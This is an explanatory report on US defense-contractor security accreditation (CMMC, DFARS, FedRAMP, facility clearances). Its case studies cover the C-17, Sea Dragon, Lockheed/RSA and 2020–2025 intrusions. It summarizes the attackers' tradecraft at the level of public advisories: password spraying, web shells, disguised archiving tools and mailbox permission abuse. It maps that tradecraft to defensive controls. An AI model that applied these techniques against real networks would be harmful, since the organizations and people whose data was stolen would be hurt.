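# Defense-sector security accreditation and breaches of accredited contractors

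## What the accreditation regimes cover

The United States buys its weapons and much of their maintenance from private companies. About 200,000 firms supply the Defense Department (also styled the Department of War since 2025), according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. These firms often keep sensitive government information on their own computers, and the government wants some assurance that it is safe. "Accreditation" here means any official finding that a company, building or computer system meets a government security standard, whether the company graded itself, a private assessor certified it or an agency signed an approval.

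Foreign states still steal from these companies, including contractors that the government has approved to hold classified secrets. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that in 2023 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most companies that do classified work, reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign entities trying to obtain classified information and technology from industry. Only some of those were computer intrusions, since the threats also include insiders and business partners with ulterior motives. The thefts may happen because the approvals are weak, or because they cover different computers from the ones the thieves entered. To judge between these explanations, one has to know what each approval covers.

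### Three kinds of information

The government sorts what contractors hold into three categories, and the category decides which rules apply.

Federal contract information is the least sensitive category. It covers material that the government provides or a company generates under a contract, and that neither intends to publish. An unpublished delivery schedule would qualify, but simple payment details and information that is already public do not.

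Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. For defense contractors, much of it is technical: engineering drawings, specifications, test data and source code with a military or space use. The definition also depends on where the information came from. Data in a company's own systems is not CUI if the company neither received it from the government nor produced it on the government's behalf, even if a foreign state might want it.

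Classified information is information that officials have formally determined needs protection in the interest of national security. It is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage," Secret if it could cause "serious damage," and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage."

One contract can involve all three, and a company may then answer to several regimes at once.

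| Regime | What the check covers | Who checks | How often | What the finding means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | 110 requirements for CUI | The company; sometimes government staff | At least every 3 years | The company may receive the contract |
| CMMC Level 1 | 15 requirements for federal contract information | The company | Every year | Eligible for Level 1 contracts |
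| CMMC Level 2 | The same 110 requirements for CUI | The company or a private assessor | Every 3 years | Eligible for Level 2 contracts |
| CMMC Level 3 | The 110, plus 24 more for critical CUI | The Defense Department's own assessors | Every 3 years | Eligible for Level 3 contracts |
| FedRAMP | Security controls of a cloud service | A private assessor, then a federal agency | Yearly tests on the traditional path | An agency accepts the remaining risk |
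| Facility clearance | Ownership, integrity, managers, need for access | DCSA, for most contractors | No expiry; reviews generally due every 12 or 18 months | Eligible for access to classified information |
| Classified-system authorization | One system's security plan and controls | The company, then DCSA | Self-inspection every year | The system may process classified information |

### The contract clause and CMMC

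The Defense Department writes its CUI rules into contracts through clause 252.204-7012 of DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. The clause covers only unclassified systems. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* (Sekiteri, 2025) describes the clause's main duties. A contractor must implement NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which assessors break down into 320 objectives. It must also report cyber incidents to the department, hand over any malicious software it finds and preserve the relevant data for 90 days. Its cloud providers must meet a federal standard, and its subcontractors take on the same duties. NIST published a third revision in May 2024, but a department deviation, summarized in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation*, keeps contractors on Revision 2.

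Enforcement at the point of award is light. Under the policy that accompanies the clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a company needs at least a "Basic" assessment no more than three years old, which it carries out itself. The contracting officer verifies that a score is on file in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, but the policy sets no minimum score. Government staff can carry out a more thorough "High" assessment. The company must provide "adequate security", which the policy defines as protective measures in proportion to the probability and consequences of a loss, so it can meet the standard and still lose data.

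In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The department responded by setting up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it simplified in 2024. CMMC mostly adds checks on whether contractors comply. Levels 1 and 2 repeat requirements that contractors already had to meet. Only Level 3 adds new ones, taking 24 of the 35 requirements in NIST SP 800-172, a supplement that NIST designed to address advanced persistent threats. These are skilled and well-funded attackers, usually state services, that pursue a target over a long period.

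A program manager picks the level for each contract based on how sensitive the information is. At Level 2, some companies may assess themselves, but GAO reports that a company whose CUI is defense-related must hire a third-party assessor, a private firm authorized by the program's accreditation body. The department's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) conducts Level 3 assessments. The requirements began to enter contracts in November 2025 under a planned three-year schedule, but the department suspended third-party certification in 2026.

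A CMMC status has a narrow legal effect as a condition of winning a contract. The program's stated aim in the rule (eCFR, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024) is to give the department "increased assurance" that contractors will safeguard information adequately. A company can win a contract on a conditional Level 2 status while some requirements remain unmet, provided that it closes the gaps within 180 days. Between assessments, the evidence of compliance is a yearly affirmation by a senior company official. If DIBCAC later inspects the company and finds that it does not comply, that result overrides the earlier status, and the company is ineligible for new awards at that level until it earns a new one. The status applies only to a particular information system, so what it covers depends on where the company draws that system's boundary.

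### FedRAMP and the cloud

Many contractors keep CUI on a cloud provider's machines, and for these the department uses a civilian government program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP authorizes commercial cloud services for federal use at three baselines, Low, Moderate and High, each with more security controls from NIST's general catalogue than the one before. The baselines follow the harm that a loss of the data would do: limited at Low, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. A High authorization therefore means that the data matter more and that the provider has more controls in place, but nobody has to show that the service would withstand a more capable attacker.

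On FedRAMP's traditional path, a private assessor tests the cloud service, and a federal agency official then signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk. Afterwards, the provider reports on its vulnerabilities every month and is tested again every year. A defense contractor that keeps controlled unclassified information (CUI) in the cloud needs a service authorized at FedRAMP Moderate or higher, or one that meets equivalent requirements. Under the CMMC rule, the contractor's own equipment that connects to the service is still part of the contractor's assessment, even when the provider is authorized.

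### Facility clearance and classified systems

Companies that do classified work fall under a separate rule, 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). The rule centers on the facility clearance, which it defines as an "administrative determination" that, from a security viewpoint, a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. Several agencies can make this determination, including DCSA, which makes it for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts.

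A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it on the basis that it needs access for a legitimate government purpose. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists the criteria officials then apply. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. Foreign owners must not have so much control or influence that access would be inconsistent with the national interest. The senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must each be eligible for access to classified information. The company also needs enough cleared staff to run a security program.

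The clearance does not expire, but it can be terminated or revoked. The company needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. It may not use the clearance in its advertising, although outsiders sometimes give weight to the words "cleared contractor".

Each computer system that handles classified information also needs its own approval. The contractor first categorizes the system by the harm a compromise would do, then selects and installs controls, assesses them itself and certifies the result to DCSA. A DCSA official reviews the package and makes what the rule calls a "risk-based decision" to authorize the system. Classified work on the system may not begin until it is authorized. The security plan that DCSA approves is the basis for all later inspections, according to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*. Changes that affect security may require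 a new authorization.

After a company is cleared, the main check is the security review, in which DCSA staff examine how the company protects classified information and rate the result. Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA has not kept up. In fiscal year 2023 it completed 3,618 reviews and was responsible for 9,611 facilities. In fiscal 2025 it completed 4,634, with more than 12,500 cleared facilities. At that pace, the average facility would wait about two years and eight months between reviews. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so.

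The conditions for a facility clearance do not cover the company's ordinary business network, where staff read email, pay suppliers and, very often, store unclassified drawings, so a clearance is not evidence of how secure that network is. The industrial security rule leaves controlled unclassified information (CUI) to the contract clauses, and eCFR's *Procedures*, the section of the rule on security reviews, places compliance with CUI requirements outside the program. It lets agencies assess a company's handling of CUI alongside a security review, but only if a classified contract also involves CUI and the agency has told the company in advance what criteria it will use.

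A large share of cleared companies have only an unclassified network. DCSA officials count about 8,000 "access-elsewhere" facilities, whose staff see classified material only at government sites or on other contractors' premises. These facilities have no classified systems on site for DCSA to authorize. Where a company does run a classified system, classified information can still end up on an unclassified one by accident. DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025, and most were contractors' reports of these data spills.

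### What it would mean for accreditation to predict resistance

An accreditation predicts resistance if accredited companies, facing the same attacker, suffer breaches less often than other companies do. In symbols, for a given attacker *T*:

P(breach | attack by *T*, accredited) < P(breach | attack by *T*, not accredited)

The phrase "facing the same attacker" matters because foreign intelligence services choose their targets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service attacks 50 of 100 accredited companies because they have more worth stealing, and breaches 20 of them. It attacks only 5 of 100 unaccredited companies and breaches 4. The accredited companies suffered five times as many breaches, but they resisted better, since 40 percent of the attacks on them succeeded, compared with 80 percent of the attacks on the others.

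Reporting rules also raise the count of known breaches at defense contractors relative to other companies. Contractors under the DFARS clause must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while a company with no such duty may not disclose an incident or may never discover it. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the policy behind the clause, partly accounts for this by forbidding officials to treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security.

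Accreditation can predict which companies are less likely to be breached without being the reason. Large companies with experienced security teams may pass assessments more easily and also be harder to steal from, in which case a certificate would be informative to an outsider even if the assessment had changed nothing. The difference between prediction and cause matters more to an official who wants to extend a regime to new companies and expects it to make them safer.

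Under the CMMC rule's definition, an advanced persistent threat pursues its objectives repeatedly and adapts to the defenders. If accreditation halved the chance that any one attempt succeeds, from 20 percent to 10 percent, and attempts were independent, an adversary that tried 20 times would have about a 99 percent chance of getting into an unaccredited company and about an 88 percent chance of getting into an accredited one. An assessment could therefore help a great deal against a criminal who tries once but very little against a state that keeps trying.

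It is also unclear which breaches to count, because an assessor can vouch only for the system they examined. A foreign intelligence service will steal a drawing from an engineer's email or a supplier's server as readily as from the system that passed the assessment.

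## Chinese thefts from aircraft and submarine contractors, and an attack Lockheed Martin stopped

Boeing held a government clearance for classified work in 2010, when Chinese hackers began copying files about its C-17 military transport aircraft from the company's internal network. The clearance did not cover that network.

### Su Bin and the C-17

Much of what outsiders know about the theft comes from the confession of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with an office in Canada who ran Lode-Tech, a small supplier of aircraft cable harnesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors*, he admitted in March 2016 that he had conspired with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into American companies' networks, including Boeing computers in Orange County, California. A judge sentenced him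 that July to 46 months in prison. The department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* identifies his partners as Chinese military officers. The group addressed its reports to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, the army's intelligence arm.

Su told the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target but did not break into computers himself. One hacker broke in and emailed Su lists of the accessible files. Su marked the ones worth taking, the hacker copied them, and Su translated some of them and helped write reports on their value. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), a hacker sent Su several lists of C-17 files on January 21, 2010, one of them about 1,381 pages long, and asked which files mattered. Five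 days later Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted. Having too many files for an intruder to read gives a network little protection if an aviation specialist can pick out the valuable ones.

The accounts of Boeing's defenses come mostly from the hackers who stole its data. *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (Paganini, 2014) quotes a report, taken from the FBI's complaint, in which the hackers described 18 domains, 10,000 PCs and "huge quantities" of security equipment. They moved within the network to avoid notice and routed the stolen data through at least three countries, one of them on poor terms with the United States. The hackers had sponsors to impress, and the FBI agent who wrote the complaint cautioned that they could have exaggerated.

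Boeing seems to have learned of the problem from the government, which it thanked for bringing "a potential compromise" to its attention, according to Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). Sciutto (2019), in *The Shadow War*, writes that the group had access for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion. SC Magazine's *The long and winding road* reports that Boeing denied any successful compromise. That denial is hard to reconcile with the complaint, quoted in The Register's *FBI* (2014), which says one of the file lists in Su's email matched the folders on Boeing's systems "in extensive detail".

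The amount stolen is much less certain than the method. The usual figure of 630,000 files on the C-17, or 65 gigabytes, comes from the hackers' own report. According to the prosecutors' sentencing filing, one of the hackers claimed 85,000 files, about a seventh as many. To value the loss, the government used only seven stolen technical orders, the manuals for flying and maintaining the aircraft, and estimated that they cost more than $1.5 million to produce.

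The U.S. Department of Justice concedes that it does not always know which company's computers the hackers entered to steal the fighter aircraft files. One stolen document was a training presentation on the mechanism that ejects missiles from inside the F-22, and it belonged to EDO, the company that made the mechanism. Another was a flight test plan for the F-35, which had taken Lockheed Martin and its partners almost 60,000 hours of work. Su translated the plan into Chinese and emailed it to a hacker in May 2012. The Lockheed engineer who wrote it noticed that the stolen version had a different team logo, a different export certification number, and pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when he finished the original in 2001, so the hackers must have found a later copy. It may have been at Lockheed, but the company also shared F-35 data with partner contractors under confidentiality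 agreements. AINonline's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) reports an FBI agent's statement that servers at two Air Force bases also held stolen data.

The FBI's complaint listed "cleared defense contractors" among the victims, according to NBC News' *Chinese Hackers Stole Boeing, Lockheed Military Plane Secrets*. Investigators found no evidence that the C-17 files included classified information, so the clearance system may still have protected classified material as intended. Su boasted that material from another program, called Project A in the court papers, had the "highest-level classification we have seen", but he was trying to sell what the group stole. He pleaded guilty to computer intrusion and illegal arms exports, not to any offense involving classified information.

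In 2010, defense contracts set no security standard for Boeing's unclassified network. The Defense Department issued the first version of DFARS 252.204-7012 in 2013, and NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015. The theft is therefore good evidence that outsiders can infer little about a company's ordinary network from its facility clearance, but it doesn't show anything about the 110 requirements that came later.

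Kidwell, in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the Air Force's investigative service, says that much of the stolen material was neither classified nor export controlled, but that together it let Chinese engineers reverse engineer many parts of the aircraft.

### Sea Dragon and the problem of aggregation

The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* reported that another Chinese group broke into a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, in January and February 2018. The hackers took 614 gigabytes about a project called Sea Dragon, along with signals and sensor data, information about submarine radio rooms and their cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Officials said the collection should have counted as classified. The Post published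 its report that June, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). Investigators attributed the theft to the Guangdong branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

The Defense Department had said publicly only that Sea Dragon would combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform to create a "disruptive offensive capability". It had requested or spent more than $300 million on the project since late 2015. According to the Post, the stolen data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could fire by 2020. Retired admiral James Stavridis told the newspaper that the electronic warfare library could show China how much the United States knew about Chinese radars.

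All of this sat on the contractor's unclassified network. The officials who spoke to the Post said that the material, "when aggregated, would be considered classified", but did not explain how so much of it came to be there. Officials and contractors normally decide item by item whether information is classified. Executive Order 13526 also allows a compilation of unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal something that none reveals alone, but somebody has to notice that this has happened. An engineer who saves sensor logs, wiring diagrams and parts lists to the company's business network may follow the rules with each file and still create a classified compilation. Moving the work to a classified system is also expensive, because the system needs its own authorization and its users need clearances. The contractor may have broken a rule, the Navy may have given it poor guidance,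 or everybody may have followed the rules.

An intruder who copies a whole network gets the compilation, even if no one has reviewed the files as a compilation. The contractor's assessment may still be accurate in the narrow sense that every file belonged on the network. Neither the DFARS clause nor CMMC adds security requirements when a company accumulates a lot of CUI (controlled unclassified information), although a program manager may choose a higher CMMC level for a sensitive program.

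It is harder to say which accreditation the contractor held, because officials did not name the company. A company doing this work would probably have had a facility clearance, but that would not have covered the breached network. The DFARS clause probably did cover it. The Navy's spokesman told the Post that companies must report incidents on networks containing CUI, which the clause requires. The clause also required contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171 by December 31, 2017, and the first breach came in January 2018. The department did not begin requiring companies to file scores until late 2020, so in early 2018 the government usually had little evidence of compliance beyond a contractor's signature.

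The public evidence comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources. The Navy declined to discuss details, and the Defense Department has not published its damage assessment. Outsiders don't know how the hackers got in or which of the 110 requirements the company had met, so they can't tell whether full compliance would have stopped them.

### The Navy's review of its own rules

In October 2018 the Secretary of the Navy ordered an outside review after "several significant compromises of classified and sensitive information". For the *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (2019), Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues conducted 85 interviews and 31 site visits across the military, other agencies and large companies. They wrote that the Navy's suppliers continued to "hemorrhage critical data", and that the system of relying on companies to share information and report their own breaches "has demonstrably failed".

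According to Bayer and colleagues, many contractors are slow to report a breach despite the 72-hour rule, partly from embarrassment. The contractors then take time to hand over their computer logs, and the department's forensic center lacks the staff to work through them quickly. The analysis can take months or years, and officials can't assess the damage or warn other companies until it is finished. Bayer and colleagues concluded that the Navy knows of only a very small subset of incidents and fully investigates fewer still. If they are right, any count of defense contractor breaches from that period is far too low, and so is any breach rate calculated from it.

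The review says that the Navy's culture "values compliance over outcomes", meaning that officials check whether a process was followed and pay less attention to whether data is still being stolen. But it also says that the Navy did not enforce compliance. A senior acquisition official had set aggressive deadlines for contractors to meet the standards, but the Navy had not enforced the deadlines, added audits, or obtained permission for its investigators to scan contractors' networks. If contractors were largely ignoring the requirements, their breaches are weak evidence against the requirements themselves. The Defense Department drew roughly this conclusion when it built CMMC.

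The Navy's own systems had similar problems. Its main internal network, the Navy/Marine Corps Intranet, was still running on an interim authorization to operate, with no full authorization expected soon. Sensitive unclassified data had accumulated on Navy networks over the years and was widely accessible, much as it had been at the Newport contractor.

Bayer and colleagues compared the Navy with companies they had chosen as good examples, and did not investigate particular breaches. Their findings are expert judgment on how the Navy managed security and cannot be used to estimate how many thefts better enforcement would have prevented.

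### The attack on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for the F-22 and F-35, faced a serious intrusion in May 2011 and says it lost nothing. The attack began at RSA, a security company that supplied it with SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. Each token computes its codes from the time and a secret number called a seed, and a server with the same seed computes the same code to check the login. Anyone who has the seed and knows which user it belongs to can produce that person's codes without the token, though they normally still need the user's PIN or password.

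On March 17, 2011, RSA disclosed that hackers had taken information related to SecurID. The hackers had emailed a few employees a spreadsheet that exploited an unpatched flaw in Adobe Flash to install a remote-control program. RSA's security team spotted the intrusion while it was under way, but the hackers still got the data out. In June RSA confirmed that Lockheed's attackers had used information stolen from RSA, and offered to replace customers' tokens.

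Lockheed said that it detected a "significant and tenacious" attack on May 21, almost immediately after it began, and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. But in 2013 Steve Adegbite, then Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, told a security conference that his team had nearly missed the intruder, who had logged in with the valid credentials of one of Lockheed's business partners. The analysts first thought the person was new to the department. They became suspicious when the account tried to get data unrelated to the partner's work, and they restricted it. Adegbite credited a method that Lockheed calls the kill chain.

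Three Lockheed employees, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), had described the method two years before Adegbite's talk in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*. The paper divides an intrusion into seven steps. An attacker has to complete all seven to steal anything, so defenders can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them.

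| Step | What the attacker does | One defense the paper lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches targets, for example by collecting email addresses | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Hides a remote-control program in an ordinary file, such as a PDF | Network sensors that recognize the hidden code |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, through a website or on a USB drive | Filters and alert users |
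| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw, or the user, to run the hidden code | Patches |
| Installation | Puts a lasting back door on the machine | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Connects the back door to a server and gives it orders | Firewall rules that block the server |
| Actions on objectives | Copies data or moves on to other machines | Review of audit logs |

Breaking one step is not enough against an attacker who keeps coming back. If each of the seven steps independently had a 20 percent chance of stopping an attempt, about 21 percent of attempts would get through (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), and an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The method helps mainly by having defenders study each attempt they stop. If they catch a back door calling its server, they work backwards to find the email that delivered it and the flaw it used. If they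 block an email at the gate, they open the attachment in a laboratory to learn what the later steps would have been. Attackers reuse tools because new ones cost money, so defenders can watch for what they found in earlier attempts. If every failure halved the chance that the next attempt succeeded, the same attacker would have only about a 36 percent chance of ever getting in, however often they tried.

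The paper's example is three emails that Lockheed received in March 2009. The first two carried malicious PDFs. The third, almost three weeks later, carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had no patch, so updating software would not have helped. The analysts could recognize the campaign because the attackers had reused parts of the earlier attempts, including the back door. The example illustrates the method convincingly, but it comes from Lockheed, which registered "Cyber Kill Chain" as a trademark, and the paper does not report how many campaigns the analysts missed.

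The 2011 intruder also bypassed most of the steps in the table, because someone who logs in with a partner's working credentials does not need to send Lockheed a malicious file or install a back door to get in. According to Adegbite, the analysts caught the intruder at the last step, when the intruder requested the wrong data.

### What explains Lockheed's success

Accreditation cannot explain why Lockheed and Boeing fared differently, because Boeing was a cleared contractor in 2010 and Lockheed was one in 2011. Lockheed's clearance did not cover the unclassified network that the intruder entered, and it gave no assurance about RSA's network, where the seeds were. The DFARS clause did not yet exist.

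Money probably mattered, since a small supplier cannot afford a team of analysts to study emails it has already blocked. But money does not explain the difference between Lockheed Martin and Boeing, two of the largest defense contractors in the world. Boeing also had the money and, if the hackers' report is right, a great deal of security equipment.

Detection fits the facts better, since Lockheed noticed the intruder itself, while Boeing apparently heard from the government. But I would not rest much on a comparison of two companies, and this one has several problems. RSA had announced its breach nine weeks before the attack on Lockheed, which gave Lockheed good reason to watch SecurID logins, and Boeing had no comparable warning that we know of. RSA detected its own intruder and still lost the seeds, so speed and the ability to cut off access must matter too. The evidence is also weaker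 for Lockheed, because only the company's word supports the claim that it lost nothing, while the FBI had the thieves' email in the Boeing case.

Su Bin emailed a Chinese translation of the F-35 flight test plan a year after the SecurID attack, so Lockheed's data was not safe even if its network was as well defended as the company says. The hackers may have taken the plan from Lockheed before or after that attack, or from a partner that held a copy and had no team of analysts like Lockheed's.

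## Intrusions into cleared contractors, 2020 to 2022

By January 2020, defense contractors that held controlled unclassified information (CUI) had been obliged for two years to meet all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Thefts after that date are better evidence about the requirements than the C-17 theft, which happened before they existed. In 2022 US agencies published detailed advisories about two such cases, a long Russian campaign against many contractors and intrusions by several hacking groups into a single organization.

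### Russian hackers in contractors' email

In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted cleared contractors since at least January 2020. According to CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks*, the targets included large and small companies and subcontractors. These companies worked for military branches from the Army to the Space Force and for intelligence programs, on projects ranging from missiles and aircraft design to logistics software.

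The hackers mostly got in by ordinary means. They guessed passwords, often by "spraying", which means trying one common password against many accounts so that no single account has enough failed logins to lock. They emailed employees links to malicious websites, using link-shortening services to hide the addresses from spam filters. They also exploited publicly known flaws in mail servers and in VPN gateways, the devices through which staff connect to the company network from outside. Their main target was Microsoft 365, the cloud service where many companies keep email and documents.

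Once inside, the hackers looked for accounts with more power. They copied the database that holds every user's credentials from domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network. In one case they logged in as a "global administrator" of a company's Microsoft 365 service and changed the permissions of an application the company already used so that it could read all the company's SharePoint pages and its users' profiles and inboxes. This method needs no malicious software. The agencies saw none in some intrusions, and the hackers probably stayed in those networks simply by logging in. When some victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were compromised, the hackers switched to others. They kept access to several contractors' networks, in some cases for at least six months.

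In one 2021 intrusion, the intruders took hundreds of documents about a company's products, relationships with other countries, and personnel and legal matters. Across the campaign they obtained export-controlled technology and learned a good deal about when the United States would develop and deploy particular weapons. The agencies thought the stolen emails could also help Russia choose people to recruit as sources.

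The agencies described the stolen material as unclassified, and the C-17 files apparently were too. They expected the hacking to continue because sensitive information is "widely available" on contractors' unclassified networks, which a facility clearance does not cover.

### A year inside one organization

The second advisory, CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (October 2022), describes a year of intrusions at one defense organization. CISA did not name the organization or say whether it held a facility clearance. Investigators concluded that several advanced persistent threat groups had probably been in the network, but CISA did not name a country or say which group did what, so the timeline may combine the work of unrelated groups.

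Some of the hackers had reached the organization's Microsoft Exchange email server by mid-January 2021, by unknown means. Within four hours they were searching mailboxes and using an administrator's account, which suggests they already had its password or found it very quickly. They returned for three days in early February, when they explored the shared drives and collected sensitive files about contracts. They compressed the files with WinRAR, an archiving program they had renamed "VMware.exe" to make it look like part of the organization's own software, and split the result into pieces of about 3 megabytes.

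In early March, hackers exploited four flaws in Exchange to install 17 web shells, programs that let an outsider run commands on a server through a web page. Later that month they installed a remote-control program on the Exchange server and two other machines. They also used Impacket, a free toolkit that lets anyone with a valid login run commands on other Windows computers through the same channels administrators use.

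The intruders used stolen credentials to take over an account for the organization's multifunction devices (typically combined printers and scanners) and gave it permission to open other people's mailboxes. They named the permission "Journaling-Logs", as if it were for routine email archiving. They also read email through a former employee's account.

From late July to mid-October, the hackers stole the remaining sensitive files with CovalentStealer, a custom program that contained file locations and logins specific to this victim. It uploaded the files to a Microsoft OneDrive folder and ran at set times so that its traffic would blend in with normal work.

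CISA's response began in November 2021, about ten months after the first known access and some weeks after the last reported theft. NSA said that CISA and an outside firm found the activity during a "hunt", a deliberate search for intruders, but the agencies did not explain what prompted it. The hackers kept their access until mid-January 2022, about two months after the response began. Responders sometimes leave intruders alone while they work out how far the intrusion has spread, but CISA did not say whether that happened here or how much data the hackers took.

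### Which requirements would have stopped them

The table lists the main steps from both cases and what full compliance with NIST SP 800-171 would have done about each. The last column is a judgment, since the agencies did not make this comparison. It assumes that the victim applied the requirements to every account and server involved, although a company only has to apply them to systems that hold or protect CUI.

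| What the hackers did | Requirement that bears on it | Likely effect of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed passwords | 3.5.3, multifactor login; 3.1.8, limits on failed logins | Prevented most attempts |
| Used old flaws in VPN gateways | 3.14.1, timely correction of flaws | Prevented |
| Used a former employee's account | 3.9.2, protection when staff leave; 3.5.6, disabling of inactive accounts | Prevented use of that account |
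| Emailed malicious links | 3.2.1, security awareness; 3.14.2, protection from malicious code | Slowed |
| Copied the account database | 3.1.5, least privilege | Slowed |
| Opened everyone's mail or files to one account or application | 3.1.5, least privilege; 3.1.7, logging of privileged actions | Slowed |
| Switched accounts after password resets | 3.5.3, multifactor login; 3.3.5, joint analysis of logs | Slowed |
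| Ran a renamed archiving program | 3.4.8, control of unauthorized software | Slowed |
| Used new Exchange flaws to plant web shells | 3.14.1, timely correction of flaws | Helped find |
| Uploaded files to OneDrive | 3.14.6, monitoring of traffic | Helped find |

Multifactor login probably matters most. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a guessed password is not enough. But requirement 3.5.3 allows codes that an employee can be tricked into typing on a fake website, while CISA urged the organization's peers to use a kind that resists phishing. In the earlier advisory, CISA and its partners also warned that a Windows network may not require the second factor again after the first login, and advised against multifactor login for service accounts, which belong to machines and programs. The account for the multifunction devices was a service account. To stop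 its misuse, the organization would have needed least privilege, the rule that each account should have only the permissions its job requires, which for an office printer do not include logging in to webmail from the internet.

Patching would have helped greatly against the Russian group but little against the Exchange attack. One VPN flaw the Russian group favored dated from 2018, and NSA had issued guidance on VPN flaws in October 2019, three months before the first activity in the advisory. A contractor that had still not fixed it in 2021 was not meeting requirement 3.14.1. Hackers were already using the four Exchange flaws when Microsoft released fixes on March 2, 2021, and the organization's attackers struck in early March. The requirement calls for correction in a "timely manner" and lets the company set its own deadline. A contractor that gave itself 30 days could have complied fully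 and still had web shells on its mail server for most of March, and installing the fix afterwards would not have removed them.

Requirement 3.4.8, which covers software, has a similar gap. A company can meet it either by blocking a list of forbidden programs or by allowing only approved ones. Renaming a program "VMware.exe" can defeat a blocklist that relies on names, but it would not get past a good list of approved programs.

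Detection is the hardest to judge. Investigators learned about the former employee's account from the organization's own Exchange server logs, but nobody had acted on that evidence in time to stop the theft. An assessor can check that a company keeps logs and that somebody reviews them, but it is much harder to check whether the reviewer would notice a login from someone who left the company last year.

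Compliance would have prevented only the steps that relied on weaknesses in passwords, old accounts or old software. Once an intruder has an administrator's login, the requirements mostly add delay and leave evidence. Nobody knows how the hackers first entered the second organization, so nobody can say that the requirements would have kept them out.

### What the agencies left out

Neither advisory gives a victim's score against the 110 requirements. The agencies wrote that the Russian hackers targeted contractors with "varying levels of cybersecurity protocols and resources", but they did not say whether the better protected companies fared better. They also did not say how many contractors the hackers tried and failed to breach. Readers therefore cannot tell from the advisories whether contractors that met the requirements were breached less often than those that did not.

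Even with scores, the comparison would be difficult because contractors mostly graded themselves in these years, and some claimed compliance they did not have. The agencies could also describe only intrusions that someone had discovered, and some victims never report theirs. Hackers who guess passwords thousands of times leave more traces than those who use an undisclosed flaw once, so advisories probably make state hackers look more ordinary than they are.

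### Contractor intrusions in 2025 and 2026

More recent public accounts include less about the victims. One of the more detailed, Recorded Future's *RedNovember Targets Government, Defense, and Technology Organizations*, covers a Chinese state-sponsored group that the threat intelligence company tracked from June 2024 to July 2025. The group, RedNovember, "likely compromised" at least two US defense contractors. Recorded Future inferred this from outside, by watching which organizations' networks communicated with servers the hackers controlled, and did not report what the group took from either contractor.

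RedNovember concentrated on edge devices, the VPN gateways, firewalls and mail servers that face the internet. These devices record little of what happens on them, so a company may satisfy the logging requirement and still have no useful record of a break-in. The group also worked fast. On May 30, 2024, somebody published a working attack on a VPN gateway made by Check Point. Between June 3 and June 6, a RedNovember server contacted Check Point gateways at 60 or more organizations. Recorded Future could not confirm that the group used the attack, but the timing suggests that the group tried.

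It also used deception. One of its documents appeared to come from the IT department of a company that works for the US Navy, and contained instructions to install a security patch. The "patch", whose file name included the company's name, was the first stage of a remote-control program. An employee who had learned to install updates promptly might have been more likely to install it.

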